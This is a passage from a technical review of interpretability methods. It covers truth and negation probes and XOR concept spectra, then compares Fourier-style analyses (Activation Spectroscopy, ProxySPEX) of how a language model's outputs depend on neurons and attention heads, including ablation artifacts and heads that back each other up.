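The best later evidence on probe failure concerns truth and negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses true and false versions of each fact, both plain and negated. It adds the truth directions for plain and negated statements to get a general truth direction, and subtracts them to get a polarity direction. If a is truth and b is negation, the general truth direction is the direction of the coefficient c_a above, and the polarity direction is that of c_ab.

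Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed both directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. By the middle layers, it generalised well to negated statements.

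The variance shares fit the formula for the probe's signal:

| Layer | Polarity direction (truth XOR negation) | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| Middle layers | falling | larger of the two |

The probe fails in layers where the XOR accounts for more of the truth-related variance than general truth does, and recovers in layers where general truth accounts for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that an earlier report of a two-dimensional truth subspace, based on layer 12, described the model partway through this transition.

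But truth and negation are related. Their XOR indicates whether the city and country match, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A model probably has to look up that match first and then reverse it for negated sentences. In that case the XOR is the basic quantity, and the model computes truth from it. These results confirm the argument about probes, but they don't show that models compute XORs for no reason.

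*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which in the formula corresponds to truth having more variance than its XOR with negation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers about whether negated statements are true. The probes decoded truth at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use it in their answers. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, corrected those answers.

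### What would the full spectrum settle?

Marks's experiment measured how decodable XORs are, but whether they stop probes for other concepts from generalising depends mostly on their salience. An XOR direction can be perfectly decodable yet have so little variance that a regularised probe hardly uses it. This would explain how XOR probes can be near-perfect while other probes still generalise, but confirming it requires measuring decodability and salience for the same concepts.

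Zeng and Wang (2026) came close to answering this question in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models a game in which each of four nonsense words called for "left" or "right", and the correct answers all reversed from time to time without warning. They averaged the activations for each of the eight combinations of context (which set of answers applied), correct response and reward. Then they trained decoders for all 35 ways to split these combinations into two groups of four. Seven of these splits are parities: the three variables, their three pairwise XORs and the three-way XOR. But the paper names only four of the 35 splits and plots the rest as unlabelled points.

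Each word's response reverses when the context does, so the XOR of context and response depends only on the word shown. A high score for that XOR would therefore be unsurprising. The response is itself an XOR that the model must compute, of the context and the word's group.

Zeng and Wang also trained decoders for context on one pair of words and tested them on another pair. In sessions where a model correctly inferred the switch, accuracy was 86.2% on the original words and 85.0% on the new ones. The context directions for different words were moderately parallel, with a score of 0.495, where 1 means fully parallel. If we treat this score as the cosine between two directions of equal length, the XOR of context and word has about a third as much variance as context. The small drop in accuracy suggests that the true fraction is lower, and noise in the averages would make the directions look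 less parallel than they are.

Lee and Kondor tested XORs in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using sentences that state whether A, B and C are true. Their classifiers received only the scores of the probes for A, B and C. They needed products of two scores to compute the XOR of A and B, and products of three to compute the XOR of all three. This shows that XOR is nonlinear in the separate concepts. Because the probe scores discard any separate XOR direction in the layer, the results are compatible with Marks's finding.

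To measure a full concept spectrum, researchers would need a set of sentences in which every combination of, say, ten concepts appears equally often. They would then report each parity's variance and R² at each layer, including 45 pairwise XORs and 968 larger ones, with a shuffled copy of the model as the baseline. If interference produces the XORs, most pairs should have some weight, and the weight should fall steadily as the number of concepts in the XOR increases. If usefulness matters more, a few meaningful pairs, such as truth and negation, should stand out. The same measurements would predict which probes fail when a given concept changes, and researchers could test those predictions.

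The spectrum could also help us decide which concepts are basic. If we describe the sentences by "city matches country" and "negated" instead of "true" and "negated", every parity keeps its variance and its R², but some change degree, since truth becomes an XOR and the match becomes a single bit. Whether XORs are less salient than basic concepts therefore depends on which concepts the researcher chooses as basic. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the match is more salient until around layer 12, after which truth is more salient.

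## Can a spectrum show which units the output depends on?

A unit's spectrum over the input bits describes what the unit encodes, but a network can encode something without using it. To study use, researchers can instead treat each unit in a layer as a bit, +1 for on and −1 for off, and expand the output in parities of these bits. A large coefficient on a single unit means the output changes with that unit on average. A large coefficient on a set of units means the effect of each one depends on the states of the others.

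"Off" can mean two things here. A researcher can record which units happen to be inactive on real inputs, or can force units off, which is called *ablation*. The difference matters even in the three-unit network that computes x₁x₂x₃, whose output is −1 + A − 2B + 2C. On real inputs, the units have these states:

| Number of +1s in the input | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | on | on | on | +1 |
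| 2 | on | on | off | −1 |
| 1 | on | off | off | +1 |
| 0 | off | off | off | −1 |

Let the three states be a, b and c, each ±1. In every row the output equals abc, which looks like a three-way interaction between units, but it also equals a − b + c, which has no interaction. Both formulas fit because only four of the eight possible patterns occur.

Ablation can show which units the output depends on. On any given input, switching off a unit removes its term from the sum, whether or not other units are on, so the expansion over ablated units has no weight above degree 1. The units' contributions add up, even though the network computes a three-way interaction between input bits.

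### Activation Spectroscopy

Reing and colleagues use the states that occur on real inputs. Their method, Activation Spectroscopy, treats the part of the network between a chosen layer and one output score as a function of the layer's on/off pattern. It then uses a modified Goldreich–Levin search to look for sets of units with large coefficients.

Most on/off patterns of a large layer never occur, and the method sets the function to 0 on all of them. Each coefficient is then proportional to the average of the output times the parity over the patterns that do occur, so the search never has to run the network on any others. But the degree of the expansion depends partly on the values assigned to the missing patterns. In the three-unit network, setting them to 0 puts half of the total weight on abc, a quarter on pairs and a quarter on single units, whereas the equally accurate formula a − b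 + c has all its weight on single units.

Missing patterns also make units redundant. Reing and colleagues give an example with five units in which only four patterns occur. Units 1 and 2 take all four combinations of on and off. Units 3 and 4 are on when units 1 and 2 match and off when they differ, while unit 5 is always on. The output always equals the state of unit 3, but eight sets of units, including the set of all five, each have a coefficient of 1/8. A researcher who saw only the coefficient for all five units would report a five-way interaction.

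To prevent this, the search applies a filter before it adds a unit to a set. It measures the correlation between the unit's state and the parity of every subset of the units already in the set, including the empty set, whose parity is constant. If the correlations are too large, the search leaves the unit out and records it as redundant. In the example, only {3}, {4} and {1, 2} remain.

If a set of units passes a strict filter, every parity of its members averages close to zero on real data, so the units behave almost like independent, balanced bits. This makes the coefficients much easier to interpret, but the filter excludes units that rarely fire. A unit active on 3% of inputs has an average state of −0.94, so the filter will reject it as if it were constant unless the threshold is very loose.

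The filter doesn't show which of two redundant units the network uses. Units 3 and 4 would have identical coefficients even if all of unit 3's outgoing weights were zero. Coefficients computed from recorded states are correlations, so a researcher still needs ablation to show that the output depends on a unit.

### The four-bit test

Reing and colleagues checked the method on a known function of four bits, which were the network's inputs, not hidden units. The function is true if x₃ and x₄ are both 1, or if the four bits are in ascending or descending order. The true influence is 0.625 for each of x₃ and x₄ (31.25% of the total) and 0.375 for each of x₁ and x₂ (18.75%).

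They compared the estimated shares with those from eight attribution methods, which score the importance of each input, mostly from the output's gradient or from the effect of removing the input. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares:

| Method | Weights set by hand | Trained network | One constant input added | 96 random inputs, 1,000 samples | 96 random inputs, 50 samples |
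|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.156 | 0.086 | 0.335 | 0.376 | 0.314 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.156 | 0.105 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.338 |
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.185 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.696 | 0.693 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley Values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | too slow | too slow |
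| Shapley Sampling | 0.156 | 0.031 | 0.469 | too slow | too slow |
| Activation Spectroscopy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |

According to the paper, the method estimated the influences perfectly from the four largest coefficients, which, ignoring signs, are 5/8 on {3, 4} and 3/8 on {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. But those four alone give influence shares of 0.327 and 0.173, an error of 0.029. Reaching zero error also requires spreading the remaining weight evenly over the other twelve sets. Each bit belongs to six of them, so every influence rises by 6/64 and the shares become exact. This works because the twelve small coefficients of this function all have the same size, which is not true of most functions.

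The constant input also favours Activation Spectroscopy. Reing and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are biased towards "active" inputs, because they gave importance to an input that never varied and so carried no information. But as with the frozen bit in pointer value retrieval, training can give such an input a large weight, so that changing it would change the network's output. The attribution scores would then be correct for the network, even though they differ from the reference answer, which describes the target function.

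The results with 96 random inputs are more convincing. With 1,000 samples, the error was about one-sixth that of the best attribution method. With 50 samples, the method reliably found only the largest coefficients and did only slightly better than Saliency.

### Dropout and a RoBERTa model

Reing and colleagues first studied hidden units in a small network that classifies MNIST digits. They varied *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. With more dropout, the search returned smaller sets, and more units were redundant with those sets. Both results make sense if dropout makes the network more likely to store the same information in several places. But they aren't independent evidence, because the filter keeps redundant units out of sets, so greater redundancy could by itself make the sets smaller.

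The largest test used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to recognise emotions in text. The search returned sets of up to four neurons in layer 10. The researchers then changed each set on 6,400 sentences, setting active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their mean activation. For 32.4% of the sentences, changing at least one of the sets altered the model's decision. This suggests that the neurons matter, but trying several sets on each sentence makes it more likely that at least one will alter the decision, so the figure needs a comparison with equally many random sets of the same sizes.

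In 0.96% of cases, changing neurons individually led to a different decision than changing them as a group. For one sentence, changing neuron 700 altered the decision, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the neurons' joint state contributes to the output.

Disagreement between the group and single-neuron results in 1% of cases is very weak evidence for joint coding, because purely additive effects can produce it too. Suppose the winning emotion leads by 2 points, changing neuron 700 lowers the lead by 3, and changing the other two neurons raises it by a total of 2. Changing neuron 700 alone reverses the decision, while changing all three leaves a lead of 1, even though the neurons don't interact. The other 99% of cases suggest that changing a group rarely did anything that changing single neurons did not. A better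 test would compare the group's effect on the output score with the sum of the individual effects.

### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues compute a Fourier expansion of a model's performance as a function of which units are forced on or off. They apply ProxySPEX to attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and they studied three groups of three adjacent layers, so each group has 96 heads.

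To switch off a head, they set its output to zero. They then multiplied the combined output of the layer's heads by 32 divided by the number still on, to make up for the missing ones. The function they expanded was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Measuring it for 5,000 random subsets of heads took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The researchers' poster gives the following shares of the fitted spectrum:

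| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The heads in a layer work in parallel on the same input, so switching one off doesn't change what the others compute. Any interactions between heads in the same layer must come from the rescaling, from later steps in the model, or from the way the researchers score the answers. The rescaling seems to matter little. If everything after it were linear, it would create only about 3% as much interaction weight as single-head weight, the same at every depth.

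Scoring by accuracy can matter a great deal. In the three-unit network, the effects of the units on the output add up exactly. But if we take the sign of the output as the answer and measure accuracy over all eight inputs, we get:

| Units kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% |
| A and B | 87.5% |
| A and C | 62.5% |
| B and C | 50% |
| A only | 62.5% |
| B only | 50% |
| C only | 62.5% |
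| None | 50% |

Single units account for only 68% of this function's variance, the pair {A, B} for 29% and the triple for 3%. Almost a third of the spectrum therefore consists of interactions that exist only because an answer is scored as either right or wrong. Butler and colleagues used right-or-wrong scoring for all three groups of layers, so the scoring doesn't obviously explain why interactions grow with depth. Expanding the score of the correct answer instead of accuracy would show how much of the trend remains. Their shares also describe the fitted trees, which may represent noise as interactions in layers where the heads have little effect on accuracy.

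The researchers then used the spectrum to prune the model. For a given number of heads to keep, they chose the subset with the highest predicted accuracy. They did the same with LASSO, a linear model that sets small coefficients to zero, and also tried the best of 5,000 random subsets. On the 111 questions they had set aside, ProxySPEX beat both alternatives in every case, and on this task pruning could even improve on the full model. The poster marks these gains in percentage points, without stating which alternative they refer to:

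| Heads kept | Layers 1–3 | Layers 14–16 | Layers 30–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +11 | +6 | +1 |
| 66% | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| 83% | +4 | +5 | +3 |

One question is worth 0.9 points, so eight of the nine gains amount to between one and seven questions each. All nine gains are positive, which is encouraging, though they share the same test questions. On average, the gains are largest in the early layers, where interactions make up the smallest share of the spectrum, and smallest in the late layers, where interactions make up the largest share. One might expect the opposite if modelling interactions were the main advantage. The late heads may have too little effect on accuracy for the choice to matter much.

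### What do two states leave out?

Recording only whether a unit is on discards how strongly it is on. For a ReLU unit whose input is Gaussian with mean zero, the on/off state accounts for 47% of the activation's variance, and the strength accounts for the rest.

Reing and colleagues acknowledge that this loss could be serious. They report that each on/off pattern corresponded to a single activation vector in all their experiments, but they don't know how general this is. It is unsurprising in a layer with many units, because two different inputs will nearly always differ in the state of at least one unit. The spectrum can mislead even when patterns and activation vectors match one to one. They do in the three-unit network, which has four of each, and its additive readout can still look like a three-way interaction.

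A more direct test is to run a network on two-valued activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaces each node's activation with one of two values, the averages above and below a threshold, and measures how much worse the model performs. Some nodes are understandable but don't fit this scheme. One takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The activations of others grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applies the restriction during training, using an autoencoder whose latents can only be 0 or 1, so their magnitude can't carry extra information.

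ProxySPEX does not binarise in this sense, because a head that stays on keeps its full output. But ablation can put the model into states it never reaches by itself. In the three-unit network, switching units off produces twelve activation vectors, eight of which never occur in the intact network. With A switched off and B and C at 4 and 2, the output is −5, although the intact network outputs only +1 or −1.

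*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is common. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In the paper's experiments, three interventions that researchers use on real models also produced unnatural activations. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that natural inputs never use, and the researcher may then mistake the result for the model's normal behaviour. The rescaling in ProxySPEX keeps the size of a layer's output roughly normal, but not necessarily its direction.

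### Compared with ordinary ablation

In ordinary ablation, a researcher removes one unit from an intact model. A single-unit coefficient averages the unit's effect over every combination of the other units. Removing A from the full three-unit network lowers accuracy by 50 points, but the average drop over all combinations of B and C is only 25. The 50-point drop describes the network as it normally runs. As with masked words, uniformly random masks almost never leave the model intact.

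The advantage of the spectrum is that it can reveal how units depend on one another. Suppose either of two heads is enough for a task. With m₁ and m₂ equal to +1 for a head that is on, performance is

¾ + ¼m₁ + ¼m₂ − ¼m₁m₂.

When either of two heads is enough for the task, removing just one from the intact model changes nothing, so ordinary ablation would miss both. If the task needs both heads, the constant term becomes ¼ and the pair's coefficient changes from negative to positive. Each head's influence is the same in both cases, so a researcher needs the sign of the pair's coefficient to tell whether either head is enough or both are needed.

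Backups seem to be common. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in several language models. None of the models lost the capability entirely, and GPT-2-large lost only 3.6% of it, because other heads compensated. The number of heads removed at once therefore affects which ones appear to matter. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that ablating more than half of the heads at once led to explanations that needed fewer heads to be equally faithful.

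Finding the most important heads may not require measuring interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches off random sets of heads and fits an additive model to the resulting accuracies, treating interactions as noise. This needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one by one, and removing as few as five of the heads it finds can lower performance on the target task by up to 60%. However, the model performs poorly if those heads are kept but most of the others are removed.

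*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) provides a check on the additive assumption. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke selected five heads per task and measured the damage from removing each of their 31 non-empty subsets. Together with the intact model, these measurements cover all 32 points of a five-bit cube, which is enough to compute an exact spectrum. In six combinations of model and task, removing all five heads together did 5% to 24% less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each head alone, so the heads' effects were roughly additive, with some overlap. Estimates from random masks identified the dominant heads in two cases but did not recover every group of five.

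Even an exact spectrum over heads would not show what information the heads carry. One head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matters for adding and subtracting clock times. After Quirke ablated it, restoring its normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt its activation came from, not an instruction to add. When Quirke copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. The corresponding score rose slightly more, by 1.34, when the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target.
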